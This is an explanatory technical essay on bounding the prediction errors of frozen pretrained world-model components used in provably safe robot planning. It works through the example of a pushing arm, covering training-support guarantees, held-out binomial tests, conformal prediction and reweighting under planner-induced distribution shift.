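# Validating pretrained world-model components by testing when their training data are unknown

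## Pretrained world-model components and the problem of unknown training data

A world model predicts what happens in an environment after a given action. Engineers write some world models by hand from equations of motion and train others with machine learning. In robotics, many of the learned models now contain a pretrained component, a neural network trained beforehand on a large, often undisclosed corpus, whose weights the builders of the world model keep fixed.

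Dianjing, a robot world model from November 2026, is a typical case. As *Most of the Way There* (2026) describes, its builders froze all the weights of MiniMax H3, a video generator with 33 billion parameters. They then trained about 114 million additional parameters, 0.34% of the model, to connect robot actions with the video that should follow them. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) at Meta froze a video encoder they had trained on more than a million hours of internet video, and added a predictor trained on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The combination planned pick-and-place movements for robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. Such planning usually uses model predictive control, in which a planner tries out candidate actions inside the model and executes the most promising one. *One from Infinity* (2026) notes that the world model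 stays fixed throughout.

Pretrained components are appealing because recordings of robots are scarce and internet video is plentiful. But when a safety argument depends on a pretrained network, whoever makes the argument cannot inspect the training data, and so cannot tell whether a given situation resembles anything in them.

### Proofs relative to a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined the family of approaches to which these safety arguments belong. A guaranteed-safe system has three parts. The world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does not.

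Suppose a robot arm must push objects around on a table without knocking any off. Its world model predicts where each object will end up after a push, its specification requires every object to stay on the table, and its verifier uses the predictions to check that the planned pushes meet that requirement.

A proof that a system is safe relative to a world model can fail in practice if the model is wrong. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, gives the example of a delivery robot that has trained mostly in the main corridor of a warehouse. It finds a rarely visited shortcut, which its world model predicts is safe. A verifier using only that model would certify the route, and its logic would be valid. But forklifts that never appeared in the training data also use the shortcut, and the robot can collide with one. The world model is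 thus one of the assumptions behind the proof. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a British government research programme on such proofs, programme director Nora Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust will concentrate in "the specs and surrounding assumptions", which humans must then audit with care.

How much a world model should be trusted depends on how it was built. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building one in levels, by how much safety each would give if it worked. The right-hand column below applies each level to the arm.

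| Level | World model | For the arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the code | A controller with no explicit predictions |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A pretrained video predictor |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, tested by whether it gives enough credence to specific human-made models | A learned model that weighs theories of friction, checked against textbook ones |
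| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that domain experts have fully audited | Contact and friction equations that engineers have reviewed |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | The same equations, with a checked derivation from basic physics |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Out of reach for any arm that pushes things |

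A single system can mix levels, for example by modeling the geometry of the arm and the table at level 3 or 4 and using a frozen level-1 network to predict how a mug slides. This is probably the realistic case, and the whole proof then depends on the level-1 network. Whether a well-tested black box satisfies the framework at all is a separate dispute.

Dalrymple and colleagues turned to world models because testing an AI system directly rests on a strong assumption, that the test inputs resemble the inputs the system will receive in use. Including a pretrained network in the world model brings back the same assumption, now about that network.

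### The number the proof needs

The arm works in steps. At each step, a camera supplies an image, the planner proposes a short push, the frozen network predicts the next few video frames, and a fixed procedure extracts the objects' positions from those frames. The error of the step is the distance between an object's predicted position and where it actually comes to rest.

Suppose we know that this error never exceeds δ, say 2 centimetres. The planner then accepts only pushes after which every predicted position lies more than 2 centimetres inside the edge, and keeps the arm still if it finds none. Since no object can be further than δ from its predicted place, every object stays on the table. Taking a fresh image before each push keeps the errors from accumulating, assuming the camera reading is accurate. Without a value for δ, the verifier has no margin to subtract and cannot prove that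 a push is safe. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same structure to planning from camera images. It gives the planner calibrated bounds on the errors of a learned world model, so that its plans stay safe despite imperfect predictions.

A bound that holds for every possible push is usually unrealistic, so a weaker version allows the error to exceed δ with probability at most ε per step. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy proved safe relative to the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 100 pushes, an ε of 1% guarantees safety with a probability of only 37%. An ε of 0.1% raises this to 90%, and reaching 99% requires an ε of about one in ten thousand. The formula requires ε to bound the chance of error at each step given that the model was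 right at the earlier steps. If ε bounds only the overall chance of error at each step, adding up those chances gives the weaker guarantee 1 − nε.

Either way, ε has to describe the pushes the arm actually makes. The deployment distribution is the distribution of situations and actions on which the component is queried in use. A figure measured on another distribution can't be assumed to be valid in the formula.

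### Trusting the model where its data lay

The training data are one natural source for the bound. The training support is the set of situations to which the training distribution gives non-zero probability, and a support-based guarantee is an assurance that predictions are reliable because the situation lies within that set. Under this approach, the model's user estimates where the training data lay, trusts the model there, and elsewhere either refuses to rely on it or widens the uncertainty around its predictions.

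Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, put the argument in exact form. Let f be the true dynamics and g the learned model, and let z be a new pair of state and action whose nearest training point is z′. Then

‖f(z) − g(z)‖ ≤ L·‖z − z′‖ + ‖f(z′) − g(z′)‖.

Here L is a Lipschitz constant of the error, a cap on how much the error can change per unit of distance. The bound widens as z moves away from the data. To get one number for a whole region, Knuth and colleagues draw balls around training points and call their union the trusted domain. Within it the error is at most

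δ = L·b + e,

where b is the largest distance from any point of the domain to its nearest training point, and e is the largest error on the training points themselves. In their one-dimensional illustration L is 0.19, b is 0.36 and e is 0.12, which gives a δ of about 0.19. The planner aims only for points at least δ inside the border of the domain, so the real system cannot drift out of it.

Knuth and colleagues estimated L statistically from extra samples, so their guarantee holds with a chosen probability. It also assumes that the true dynamics are deterministic. They demonstrated the method with learned models of a quadrotor and a seven-joint Kuka arm. A baseline that planned with the same learned dynamics but ignored the error bound could become unsafe. The method is a reasonable way to get δ when a model's makers still have the training set. But calculating b requires the location of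 every training point, and calculating e requires the true outcome at each.

### A corpus that nobody outside can map

When a pretrained network's training data are unknown, its user can't use them to define the domain in which to trust its predictions. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) fine-tunes the video generator Veo 2 to predict camera frames from a robot's future poses. The paper describes Veo's original training data as "a large dataset of videos, images, and associated annotations", which Google filtered for quality and safety and cleared of near-duplicates. This description is too general to define a trusted domain.

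Model developers commonly disclose little about their training data, and they have become less open overall. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though some of the indicators and companies changed between the two years. Training data were among the topics on which companies disclosed least.

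Regulation will not fill this gap in knowledge about training data. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) does not require the "exact mix and composition of data sources". Providers name their main datasets and the most heavily scraped web domains, and give the size of the data as one of three very broad ranges. The summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights. It may do that well enough, but it would not help anyone decide whether the corpus contained a particular event, such as a glass sliding across a wet table. Compliance also began slowly, with enforcement not due to start until August 2026. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for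 GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched exhaustively and found five published summaries as of 12 January 2026, none of them from a major provider.

Disclosing the training sources does not solve the problem by itself, either. Assran and colleagues list every source used to train V-JEPA 2, along with its sampling weight. Most of the 22 million samples are clips from a public collection of YouTube videos. Watching the million hours of video would take one person about 114 years without a break. A computer could search the corpus for the nearest match to a given scene, but this requires a measure of distance between videos, and no agreed measure reflects whether two pushes will have similar outcomes.

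Internet video also doesn't record which actions caused the events it shows, which is a serious gap for world models. The arm's proof requires support made up of pairs of a situation and a push. V-JEPA 2's million hours of video contain no such pairs; only the 62 hours of robot recordings do. Limiting the trusted domain to those recordings would give up most of the intended benefit of pretraining.

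### Large errors inside the support

Even if a developer handed over the corpus with a perfect map of it, the bound would not follow, because non-zero probability is a very weak condition. If every camera image contains a little Gaussian noise, every possible image has non-zero density, and the support rules out nothing. Even with a stricter threshold, the network may predict rare events badly, because training usually minimises average error and rare events barely change the average. If one kind of push makes up one millionth of the data and the network mispredicts it by 10 centimetres, that adds only a ten-thousandth of a millimetre to the mean error.

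The formula of Knuth and colleagues supports the same point. Closeness to the data controls only b, while L and e describe the model's errors and have to be measured. Before drawing the trusted domain, Knuth and colleagues drop training points where the model's error is unusually large, so being in the training data is not enough for a point to be trusted.

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) examined programs that reject inputs unlike an image classifier's training data, on the theory that a network performs well on inputs that resemble what it trained on. They simulated a perfect detector, which rejects every foreign input and accepts every familiar one, and counted how many of the network's mistakes it caught. Even in the easiest case, where the foreign inputs were objects from categories the network had never trained on, the detector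 missed more than 7% of the mistakes in most experiments, because those mistakes were on familiar inputs. One of the networks misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it had trained on. These are small classifiers of an older generation, so the 7% figure should not be applied to video models, but larger networks can also make mistakes on inputs that resemble their training data.

Guérin and colleagues also doubt that "inside the distribution" has a clear meaning for images. When they brightened test photographs in stages, accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%, and no stage marked an obvious edge of the distribution. Many detectors use a network's uncertainty, or the distance between its internal features, as a sign that an input is outside the distribution. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither quantity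 measures this, and that larger models and more data do not fix the problem. Methods that estimate the density of the data directly also have limits.

Distance from the training data is still a useful warning sign. Networks tend to get worse as inputs move away from what they trained on, and *One from Infinity* warns that frozen pretrained features are sensitive to such mismatches. But distance alone is not enough for the proof, which needs a bound.

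### Testing the predictions instead

The alternative is to treat the network as a fixed black box and measure its errors, without asking where its training data came from. There are three kinds of reference to measure against.

Testing on held-out observations is the most direct way to validate the component. Someone has the arm push objects a few thousand times, records where each one comes to rest, and compares the results with the network's predictions. The fraction of pushes with an error above 2 centimetres is an estimate of ε for further pushes drawn in the same way, so the test pushes must represent the deployment distribution. The recordings also count as validation data only if no one used them to train or tune the component. This is hard to confirm when, as Wan and colleagues found, no company adequately discloses how far its training data overlap with its tests.

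A trusted simulator, one whose accuracy has been established independently, can replace the real table as the reference for judging the learned model. Testers can run the same push through the simulator and the network as often as they like and compare the results, even for pushes that would send real glasses over the edge. They can also search for the situations where the network does worst. These tests measure the network's disagreement with the simulator, so the bound on the network's error for the real arm is that disagreement plus the simulator's own error.

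A runtime monitor is a program that tests, while the arm is working, whether the component's predictions can still be relied on, and triggers a fallback if they cannot. After each push, the monitor compares where the camera shows the mug went with the prediction, and stops the arm if the gap is too large. Dalrymple and colleagues include such monitors in their sketch of a safe self-driving car, where a failed check hands control to a backup system with a simpler specification. The monitor's evidence comes from the deployment distribution itself, which neither of the other tests can guarantee. But that evidence arrives only after the push, when the mug may already have fallen.

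## What a held-out test proves about a frozen model

Testers can bound the error rate of the arm's video network without knowing anything about its training data. Once its weights are fixed, the network is a function that turns a camera image and a proposed push into a prediction. If testers draw pushes at random and record the error of each prediction, the errors are independent draws from a single unknown distribution, so ordinary statistics can estimate how often they exceed 2 centimetres. The training data affect how large the errors are, but testers don't need to know what the data were to generalize from the sampled pushes to the next one.

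### What the test assumes

The exact condition, given in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024), is that the validation points and the future point are exchangeable given the pretraining data. This means that, with those data fixed, reordering the points would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution always meet this condition. Testers don't need to see the pretraining data, because those data matter to the argument only through the network they produced, which no longer changes.

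For the arm, everything between the camera and the predicted positions therefore has to stay as it was during the test. That includes the weights, the image resolution, the video generator's settings and the software that extracts positions from the predicted frames. A generator that starts from random noise may give different predictions for the same push, but this does no harm as long as the noise comes from the same source in the test and in use. If the network runs on its developer's servers and the developer updates it, testing has to start again.

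A model tends to make smaller errors on pushes already used to train or tune it than on future pushes. Tuning is easy to overlook. A tester who compares ten networks on the same 3,000 pushes and keeps the best has used those pushes for tuning, so the winner's score is probably too good.

The test pushes must also come from the deployment distribution. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that this distribution can change after testing. For example, human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them, and an earlier safety record might then no longer apply. Weighted versions of conformal prediction can correct for some shifts of this kind if testers know how the distribution has changed.

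Most of the bounds below require independent draws, which is a stricter condition than exchangeability. Three thousand pushes of the same six mugs on one table, all recorded in one afternoon, share lighting and friction, so they are much weaker evidence about other tables than three thousand independent draws would be.

### A test without failures

Let p be the unknown probability that the network's error on a random push exceeds 2 centimetres. The chance that n independent pushes all stay within 2 centimetres is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

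(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

With 3,000 pushes and no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is about 0.1%. If the true error rate were any higher, fewer than one test in twenty would have no failures. The 95% describes how often the procedure gives a correct bound when testers repeat it from scratch, so the bound from any particular test may be wrong. Raising the confidence to 99.9% for the same bound takes only about 6,900 pushes without a failure.

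Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives the general form of the bound. If k of the n pushes fail, the bound is the largest error rate at which a test would produce k or fewer failures at least 5% of the time. One failure in 3,000 pushes raises the bound to 0.16%, and ten failures to 0.57%. Vovk reports that several researchers have found this simple estimate "surprisingly difficult to beat".

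The exact binomial formula is worth using when error rates are small, because Hoeffding's inequality, a common shortcut that Vovk also works through, would require about 1.5 million failure-free pushes to reach the same 0.1%. A clean record is also easy to overinterpret. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles without a test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably less than one in a million miles. If each mile is an independent trial, the record supports that figure with only 63% confidence. The 95% upper bound is three failures per million miles.

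### Letting the data choose the margin

The binomial test starts from a tolerance, here 2 centimetres, and bounds how often the network exceeds it. Conformal prediction works in the other direction. Testers choose how often the truth should fall inside the prediction set, and the validation errors determine how large the set must be. The version for a frozen model, split conformal prediction, takes four steps. For 500 validation pushes and 90% coverage they are:

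1. Run the network on all 500 pushes and record the distance between each predicted resting place and the real one.
2. Sort the 500 errors from smallest to largest.
3. Multiply 0.9 by 501 and round up, which gives 451. Take the 451st smallest error as δ.
4. Around each new prediction, draw a circle of radius δ.

This works because adding the next push's error to the list makes 501 exchangeable errors, so the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 501 (leaving ties aside). It falls inside the circle if its rank is 451 or lower, which has a probability of 451/501, or just over 90%. Using the 450th smallest error as the radius would give only 450/501, or 89.8%.

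The guarantee holds even if the network is bad, but the errors will be large and so will the circle. If δ comes out at 40 centimetres on a table 60 centimetres wide, the planner will find no push it can accept. The circle also doesn't have to be the same size everywhere. Testers can use any score that measures how badly an outcome fits a prediction. For example, they can divide the error by the network's own estimate of its uncertainty, so that the circle grows when the network is unsure. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in applying the method, because a poor one leads to needlessly large sets.

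The 90% is an average over all the validation samples testers might draw. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the guarantee controls only the mean of the coverage, and that the lower tail of the coverage distribution determines how often testers draw a sample that gives low coverage. For continuous errors, replacing each error by its percentile in the true error distribution gives 500 uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. The actual coverage of the circle is the 451st smallest of these, so it follows a Beta distribution with parameters 451 and 50, whatever the network or task. Its mean is 90% and its standard deviation is about 1.3 percentage points. Roughly nine validation samples in ten give a coverage between 88% and 92%.

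*Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) notes that the coverage varies from one validation sample to another but is fixed once calibration is complete, though the testers don't know its value. They could measure it on another 500 pushes, but that measurement has its own noise. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) derives the distribution of such measurements, and its formula gives a higher standard deviation here, about 1.9 points. A measured coverage of 87% would therefore not show that anything had gone wrong.

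A safety argument needs a reliable figure for the testers' actual sample, and the Beta distribution can provide one. Taking the 462nd smallest error instead of the 451st gives 95% confidence that the coverage is at least 90%. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) uses the same distribution to calculate how much validation data a method for predicting which states a system can reach needs for a given confidence.

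In this stricter form, conformal prediction and the binomial test are the same calculation. If testers take the largest of 3,000 errors as δ, they can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of future errors will exceed it, which matches the bound from 3,000 pushes without a failure. In practice, a model can fail the test if the tolerance is fixed in advance, whereas conformal prediction sets a larger δ when the errors are larger.

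### What an average can hide

These guarantees are all marginal, meaning they hold on average over the deployment distribution but may be false for a particular kind of push. Suppose 2% of pushes involve a glass, and the network gets every one of them badly wrong while predicting everything else within 2 centimetres. Then 98% of its predictions are within tolerance, and it easily passes a test that requires 95%.

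Conformal prediction doesn't solve this. For 95% coverage with 500 validation pushes, testers take the 476th smallest error as δ, which leaves 24 larger errors. About ten of the 500 pushes involve a glass, and their errors can all be among those 24. The resulting circle then covers the truth in 95% of all pushes, about 97% of pushes without a glass, and none of the pushes with one. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example in which a doctor's predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but could still be wrong for every patient under 25.

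A low overall error rate does limit the error rate within a group. If the overall rate is at most ε, a group that makes up a share s of all pushes can have an error rate of at most ε/s. Glass makes up 2% of pushes, so the 0.1% bound from 3,000 clean pushes caps its error rate at 5%. To lower that cap to 0.1%, testers would need an overall bound of 0.002%, which takes about 150,000 clean pushes. Around 3,000 of those would involve a glass, the same number they would need if they tested glass alone. The other 147,000 provide almost no information about glass, so testers who know that glass is a risk should test it separately.

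### Why no test covers every situation

Ideally, the circle would have 90% coverage for each individual combination of camera image and push, which statisticians call conditional coverage. Lei and Wasserman (2012) proved in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* that no method can usefully guarantee this from a finite sample without assumptions about the distribution, and Vovk proved a version of the same result.

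Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose a method guarantees 90% coverage in every situation, whatever the distribution. Let x be one exact situation and y any outcome, however absurd, such as the mug landing three metres away. The guarantee must also hold in a world identical to ours except that, with a tiny probability η, the situation is exactly x and the outcome is exactly y. Camera images practically never repeat to the last pixel, so in that world x occurs only in this special case, and y always follows. To meet the guarantee there, the method must include y in its prediction set for x at least 90% of the time.

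But the method uses only 500 validation pushes, and the chance that the special case appears among them is at most 500η. As η shrinks towards zero, samples from the two worlds become impossible to tell apart, so the method must include y at least 90% of the time in our world too. The same argument works for every other y, so with at least 90% probability the prediction set is infinitely large. A method that ignored the data and predicted "anywhere" 90% of the time and "nowhere" otherwise would meet the guarantee equally well.

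The proof depends on the method assuming nothing about the distribution. Assuming that errors cannot jump between similar situations rules out the imaginary world. Knuth and colleagues make this kind of assumption with their Lipschitz constant. Lei and Wasserman show that, under smoothness conditions, their method approaches conditional coverage as the sample grows. The guarantee then depends on the assumption, which anyone relying on it must justify for a network with billions of parameters and for objects that can behave abruptly, such as a glass that either slides or tips over.

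Barber and colleagues studied a less ambitious guarantee, which protects every group above a certain size without naming the groups in advance. To get 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 2% of cases, it is enough to aim for an overall coverage of 1 − 0.05 × 0.02, which is 99.9%, but this makes the prediction sets much larger. They proved that when situations vary continuously, no assumption-free method with the same guarantee can produce substantially smaller sets on average.

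### Naming the groups in advance

Testers can get a separate 90% guarantee for each group if they choose the groups before they look at the validation data. Vovk, and later Angelopoulos and colleagues, describe the basic method, which is to run the conformal procedure separately within each group. The arm would then have one δ for mugs and another, probably larger, for glasses.

Every group needs its own data, however. With a target of 95%, the procedure uses the 11th smallest error when there are ten glass pushes. Only ten errors exist, so the circle has to be infinite. Each group needs at least 19 pushes for 95% coverage and 999 for 99.9%, which limits how finely testers can divide up the situations. Within a group, the guarantee is again only an average, so coverage may meet the target for glasses overall but fall short for wet ones.

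A real push can also belong to several groups at once, as when the glass is wet and stands near the edge. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, developed a method for overlapping groups that guarantees at least the target coverage in each group. It limits the excess to the number of groups divided by (n + 1) times the group's share. With five groups and 500 pushes, the limit for a group with a 2% share is about 50 percentage points, which is useless because the circles for that group may still be far too large. With 50,000 pushes, the limit falls to about half a point. In a simulation with a 90% target, ordinary split conformal prediction had uneven coverage across two bands of inputs, while a randomised version of their method met the target in both.

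For safety, the most interesting groups may be those defined by outcome, such as all pushes that leave a glass near the edge. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the guarantees for overlapping groups to cases where membership depends on both the situation and its outcome. This is useful when the camera can't show which group a push belongs to.

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested a robot that had to tilt an opaque bottle without spilling any rice. The bottle was either empty or filled with rice, and the camera could not show which until rice came out. The robot's world model used a pretrained image encoder, DINOv3. A controller let a motion go ahead only if the predicted probability of a spill was below a threshold. Kim and colleagues set the threshold by applying conformal prediction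 to 50 motions that had all ended in a spill. The guarantee therefore applied only to motions that would cause a spill, of which the controller should let through at most 12%.

Rice spilled in 14% of 50 new trials with a full bottle, consistent with the target. But the model with only a camera often gave low spill probabilities to motions that did spill, so the threshold had to be very strict, at 2%, and the controller also stopped 82% of the harmless motions with an empty bottle. With a touch sensor added, the spill rate was also 14%, but the controller stopped only 40% of the harmless motions. Calibration made both models about equally safe in this experiment, but it could not supply the information that the camera lacked.

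### From one push to a whole run

A safety proof usually covers a whole run of the system. Dalrymple and colleagues' formula, (1 − ε)ⁿ, applies only if ε bounds the chance of error at each step, given that the earlier steps had no errors. A held-out test doesn't establish this, because it bounds only the average error rate over all pushes.

An arm might work through the same 1,000 kinds of push in every run, in a different order each time. If the network predicts 999 of them perfectly and always fails on the other one, its error rate is 0.1%. The formula gives a 37% chance that a run contains no errors, but every run contains one. The formula can also give too low a figure. If one run in a thousand goes wrong at every step and the others are perfect, the error rate is again 0.1%, but 99.9% of runs are free of errors. A marginal error rate of 0.1% is therefore compatible with any share of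 error-free runs from 0 to 99.9%.

With such a rate, it is safe to use the weaker guarantee that a run of n pushes is error-free with probability at least 1 − nε, known as the union bound. A run contains at most nε errors on average, and the chance of at least one error cannot exceed that average, regardless of how errors within the run depend on one another. The table compares the two calculations, and its last column gives the number of failure-free test pushes needed to establish ε with 95% confidence.

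| Pushes per run | ε per push | Formula (1 − ε)ⁿ | Union bound 1 − nε | Clean test pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 90.5% | 90% | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 37% | 0% | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 90.5% | 90% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 3 million |

For 100 pushes at an ε of 0.1%, the choice of calculation hardly matters. For 1,000 pushes at the same rate, the union bound gives nothing useful, and the 37% from the formula depends on an assumption that the test did not check.

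After 3,000 clean test pushes, the proof supports 95% confidence that at least 90% of 100-push runs will stay within the error bound throughout. The verifier cannot remove the remaining 5% of doubt, because it depends on which pushes happened to be in the validation sample. The arm may well be safer than the proof can show, because an error above 2 centimetres causes an accident only if the object was close enough to the edge.

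The last row of the table is for a target of 99.9% safety over 1,000 pushes. This requires an error rate of at most one in a million per push, which takes about 3 million test pushes without an error to show. A single arm making one push every ten seconds, nonstop, would need almost a year. One error would raise the total to about 4.7 million pushes. At this level the formula and the union bound give practically the same answer, so even a proof that errors were independent would barely reduce the testing needed.

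The network must also be much better than the bound requires if it is to have a good chance of passing. If its true error rate were exactly one in a million, it would pass a test of 3 million pushes only 5% of the time. To pass 90% of the time, it would need an error rate of around one in 28 million. Testers could reduce the test to about 1 million pushes, which is still very large, if they took the largest observed error as δ and gave up the 95% confidence for a guarantee that holds on average over validation samples.

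Testers can also treat each run as a single test, which fails if the largest error in the run exceeds 2 centimetres. After 3,000 runs without a failure, they can be 95% confident that at least 99.9% of future runs will pass. At 1,000 pushes per run, this still takes 3 million pushes, but the pushes within a run can depend on each other in any way, as long as the runs are independent.

Conformal prediction also works on whole runs. Testers take the largest error from each of 500 runs and set δ to the 451st smallest of these. This δ bounds the error on every push of the next run with 90% probability. Kim and colleagues calibrated on whole trajectories, with one score for each motion that ended in a spill. Their 50 trajectories were enough for a 12% target, but a 0.1% target would need at least 999.

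Testing whole runs makes the planner's role clearer, because the planner chooses the pushes in each run. The guarantee covers future runs only if the same planner produces them with the same settings. One of those settings is δ, the margin the planner keeps from the edge of the table, and testers don't know its value until they have measured the errors.

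## What happens when a planner changes which predictions are asked for

A planner chooses which actions its world model makes predictions for, so changing the planner changes the deployment distribution. Suppose testers validate the arm's network on random pushes, 90% short and 10% long. The network's error exceeds 2 centimetres on 1% of the short pushes and 20% of the long ones, or 2.9% overall. If a planner tuned for speed then makes 60% of its pushes long, the error rate rises to 12.4%, although neither the network nor the physics has changed. Conformal prediction fails for the same reason. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that when cases with small errors are over-represented in the validation data, the calculated δ is too small.

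Even the choice of δ can shift the distribution, since a larger safety margin leads to different pushes, with different errors. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, describe this as a "chicken-and-egg" problem for a car near a pedestrian. The car's plan depends on how far the pedestrian might stray from a predicted path, but what the car does also affects how far the pedestrian strays.

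### Reweighting the validation errors

Testers who know how the distribution has changed can correct for it. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, worked out the correction for frozen world models. Let P be the distribution of the validation data and Q the deployment distribution, and let s be a situation and a an action. If the same situation and action lead to the same distribution of outcomes under both, the density ratio between Q and P is

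w(s, a) = [Q(s) / P(s)] × [Q(a | s) / P(a | s)].

The state-occupancy term, Q(s)/P(s), compares how often a situation comes up in deployment and in validation. The action term compares how often each policy chooses a given action in that situation. The physics is the same in both settings, so it cancels out. If a mug stands near the edge twice as often in deployment as in validation, and the planner then chooses a long push three times as often, a long push near the edge has a weight of 2 × 3 = 6.

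Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, counts each validation error in proportion to its weight. For 90% coverage, δ is the smallest radius for which the errors within it carry at least 90% of the total weight. The total includes the weight of the new push, whose error is treated as infinite because it is still unknown. With 500 validation errors and equal weights, δ is the 451st smallest error, as before. If the new push alone carries more than 10% of the total weight, the circle is infinite. The guarantee is marginal under Q and, like the unweighted one, is an average over validation samples. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) shows that a somewhat higher coverage target again gives a guarantee for the testers' actual sample.

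In practice, testers usually have to estimate the ratio. They can train a classifier to tell validation pushes from deployment pushes and convert its probabilities into odds. This requires only the images and the proposed pushes, so they don't need to know the outcomes of the planner's pushes. The estimated ratio is the exact ratio for some other distribution, Q̂, and the coverage guarantee is valid for Q̂. Mittal and Gupta prove that using it for Q costs at most the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event:

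coverage under Q ≥ target − TV(Q, Q̂).

A distance of 1% does little harm to a 90% target, since it raises the error rate that the guarantee allows from 10% to 11%. But with a 99.9% target, it raises that rate from 0.1% to 1.1%.

### An experiment with a frozen robot model

Mittal and Gupta tested the method on DINO-WM, a released world model that predicts the visual features of the next camera frame from recent frames and a robot's action. They kept it frozen and measured its errors on 192 one-step transitions from 15 recorded episodes in which a real Franka arm picked, pushed and folded things. The errors had a correlation of 0.80 with the size of the arm's movement.

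To create a shift, Mittal and Gupta drew validation samples weighted toward small movements and deployment samples weighted toward large ones. At the strongest setting, the weights ranged from 0.05 to 20. They drew 500 transitions for calibration and 10,000 for evaluation, with replacement, and repeated the procedure fifty times. The table gives the coverage they measured for a 90% target.

| Total variation distance between P and Q | Unweighted | Learned weights | Weights clipped at 5 | Effective sample size, learned weights |
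|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 500 |
| 24.6% | 81.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 46.4% | 69.0% | 91.8% | 90.8% | 175 |
| 63.7% | 55.0% | 90.9% | 83.8% | 73 |

Under the strongest shift, ordinary calibration covered only 55.0% of outcomes. Learned weights brought coverage back to 90.9%, and exact weights gave 91.0%. The effective sample size, roughly the number of equally weighted observations that would give the same precision, fell from 500 to 73 because a few large movements carried most of the weight. The average radius also had to grow from 0.94 to 1.28 with weighting.

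The experiment confirms that reweighting works when testers can estimate the ratio well, but estimation was unusually easy here. The shift depended only on the size of the movement, a single number that was also the classifier's only input. The classifier's formula could fit the true ratio exactly. Both samples came from the same 192 transitions, and no planner chose any of the actions. A real planner can change the distribution of whole camera images in ways that testers haven't anticipated. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reports that these methods have been used less because such ratios are difficult to evaluate, particularly in high-dimensional spaces.

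Mittal and Gupta also limit their guarantee to single steps. The action ratios multiply over a whole run. If the planner is 1.5 times as likely as the validation policy to choose each of 20 pushes, the ratio for the run is about 3,300.

The assumption that outcomes depend only on the recorded situation and action can also fail. Suppose the technicians who made the validation recordings knew which opaque bottles were full and tilted those gently. In their data, fast tilts almost never cause spills, because the bottles tilted fast were almost always empty. A planner that can't tell full bottles from empty ones will tilt some full ones fast, so the same image and tilt will lead to spills more often than in the recordings. Weighting the recordings by image and tilt can't correct for this.

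### Capping the largest weights

Clipping, which caps every weight at a maximum, is a common way to keep a few observations from dominating. Mittal and Gupta found that a cap of five raised the effective sample size under the strongest shift from 73 to 125 but lowered coverage to 83.8%. The cap reduced the influence of the largest movements, so the model was calibrated for a distribution with fewer large movements than the target. The total variation distance from the target rose from 0.9% to 18.7%.

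Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, show how to clip weights and keep the coverage guarantee. They estimate how much weight the cap removes and raise the coverage target to compensate. Their motivating example is a small region that is much more common in deployment than in validation. Suppose 1% of the planner's pushes fall in a region that contains only one in 100,000 validation pushes, while the others follow the validation distribution. Each push in that region has a weight of about 1,000. A sample of 3,000 validation pushes probably contains none from the region, but a single one would carry about a quarter of the total weight. Capping weights at five removes this instability but lowers coverage by about one percentage point, so testers can aim for 91% to get 90%.

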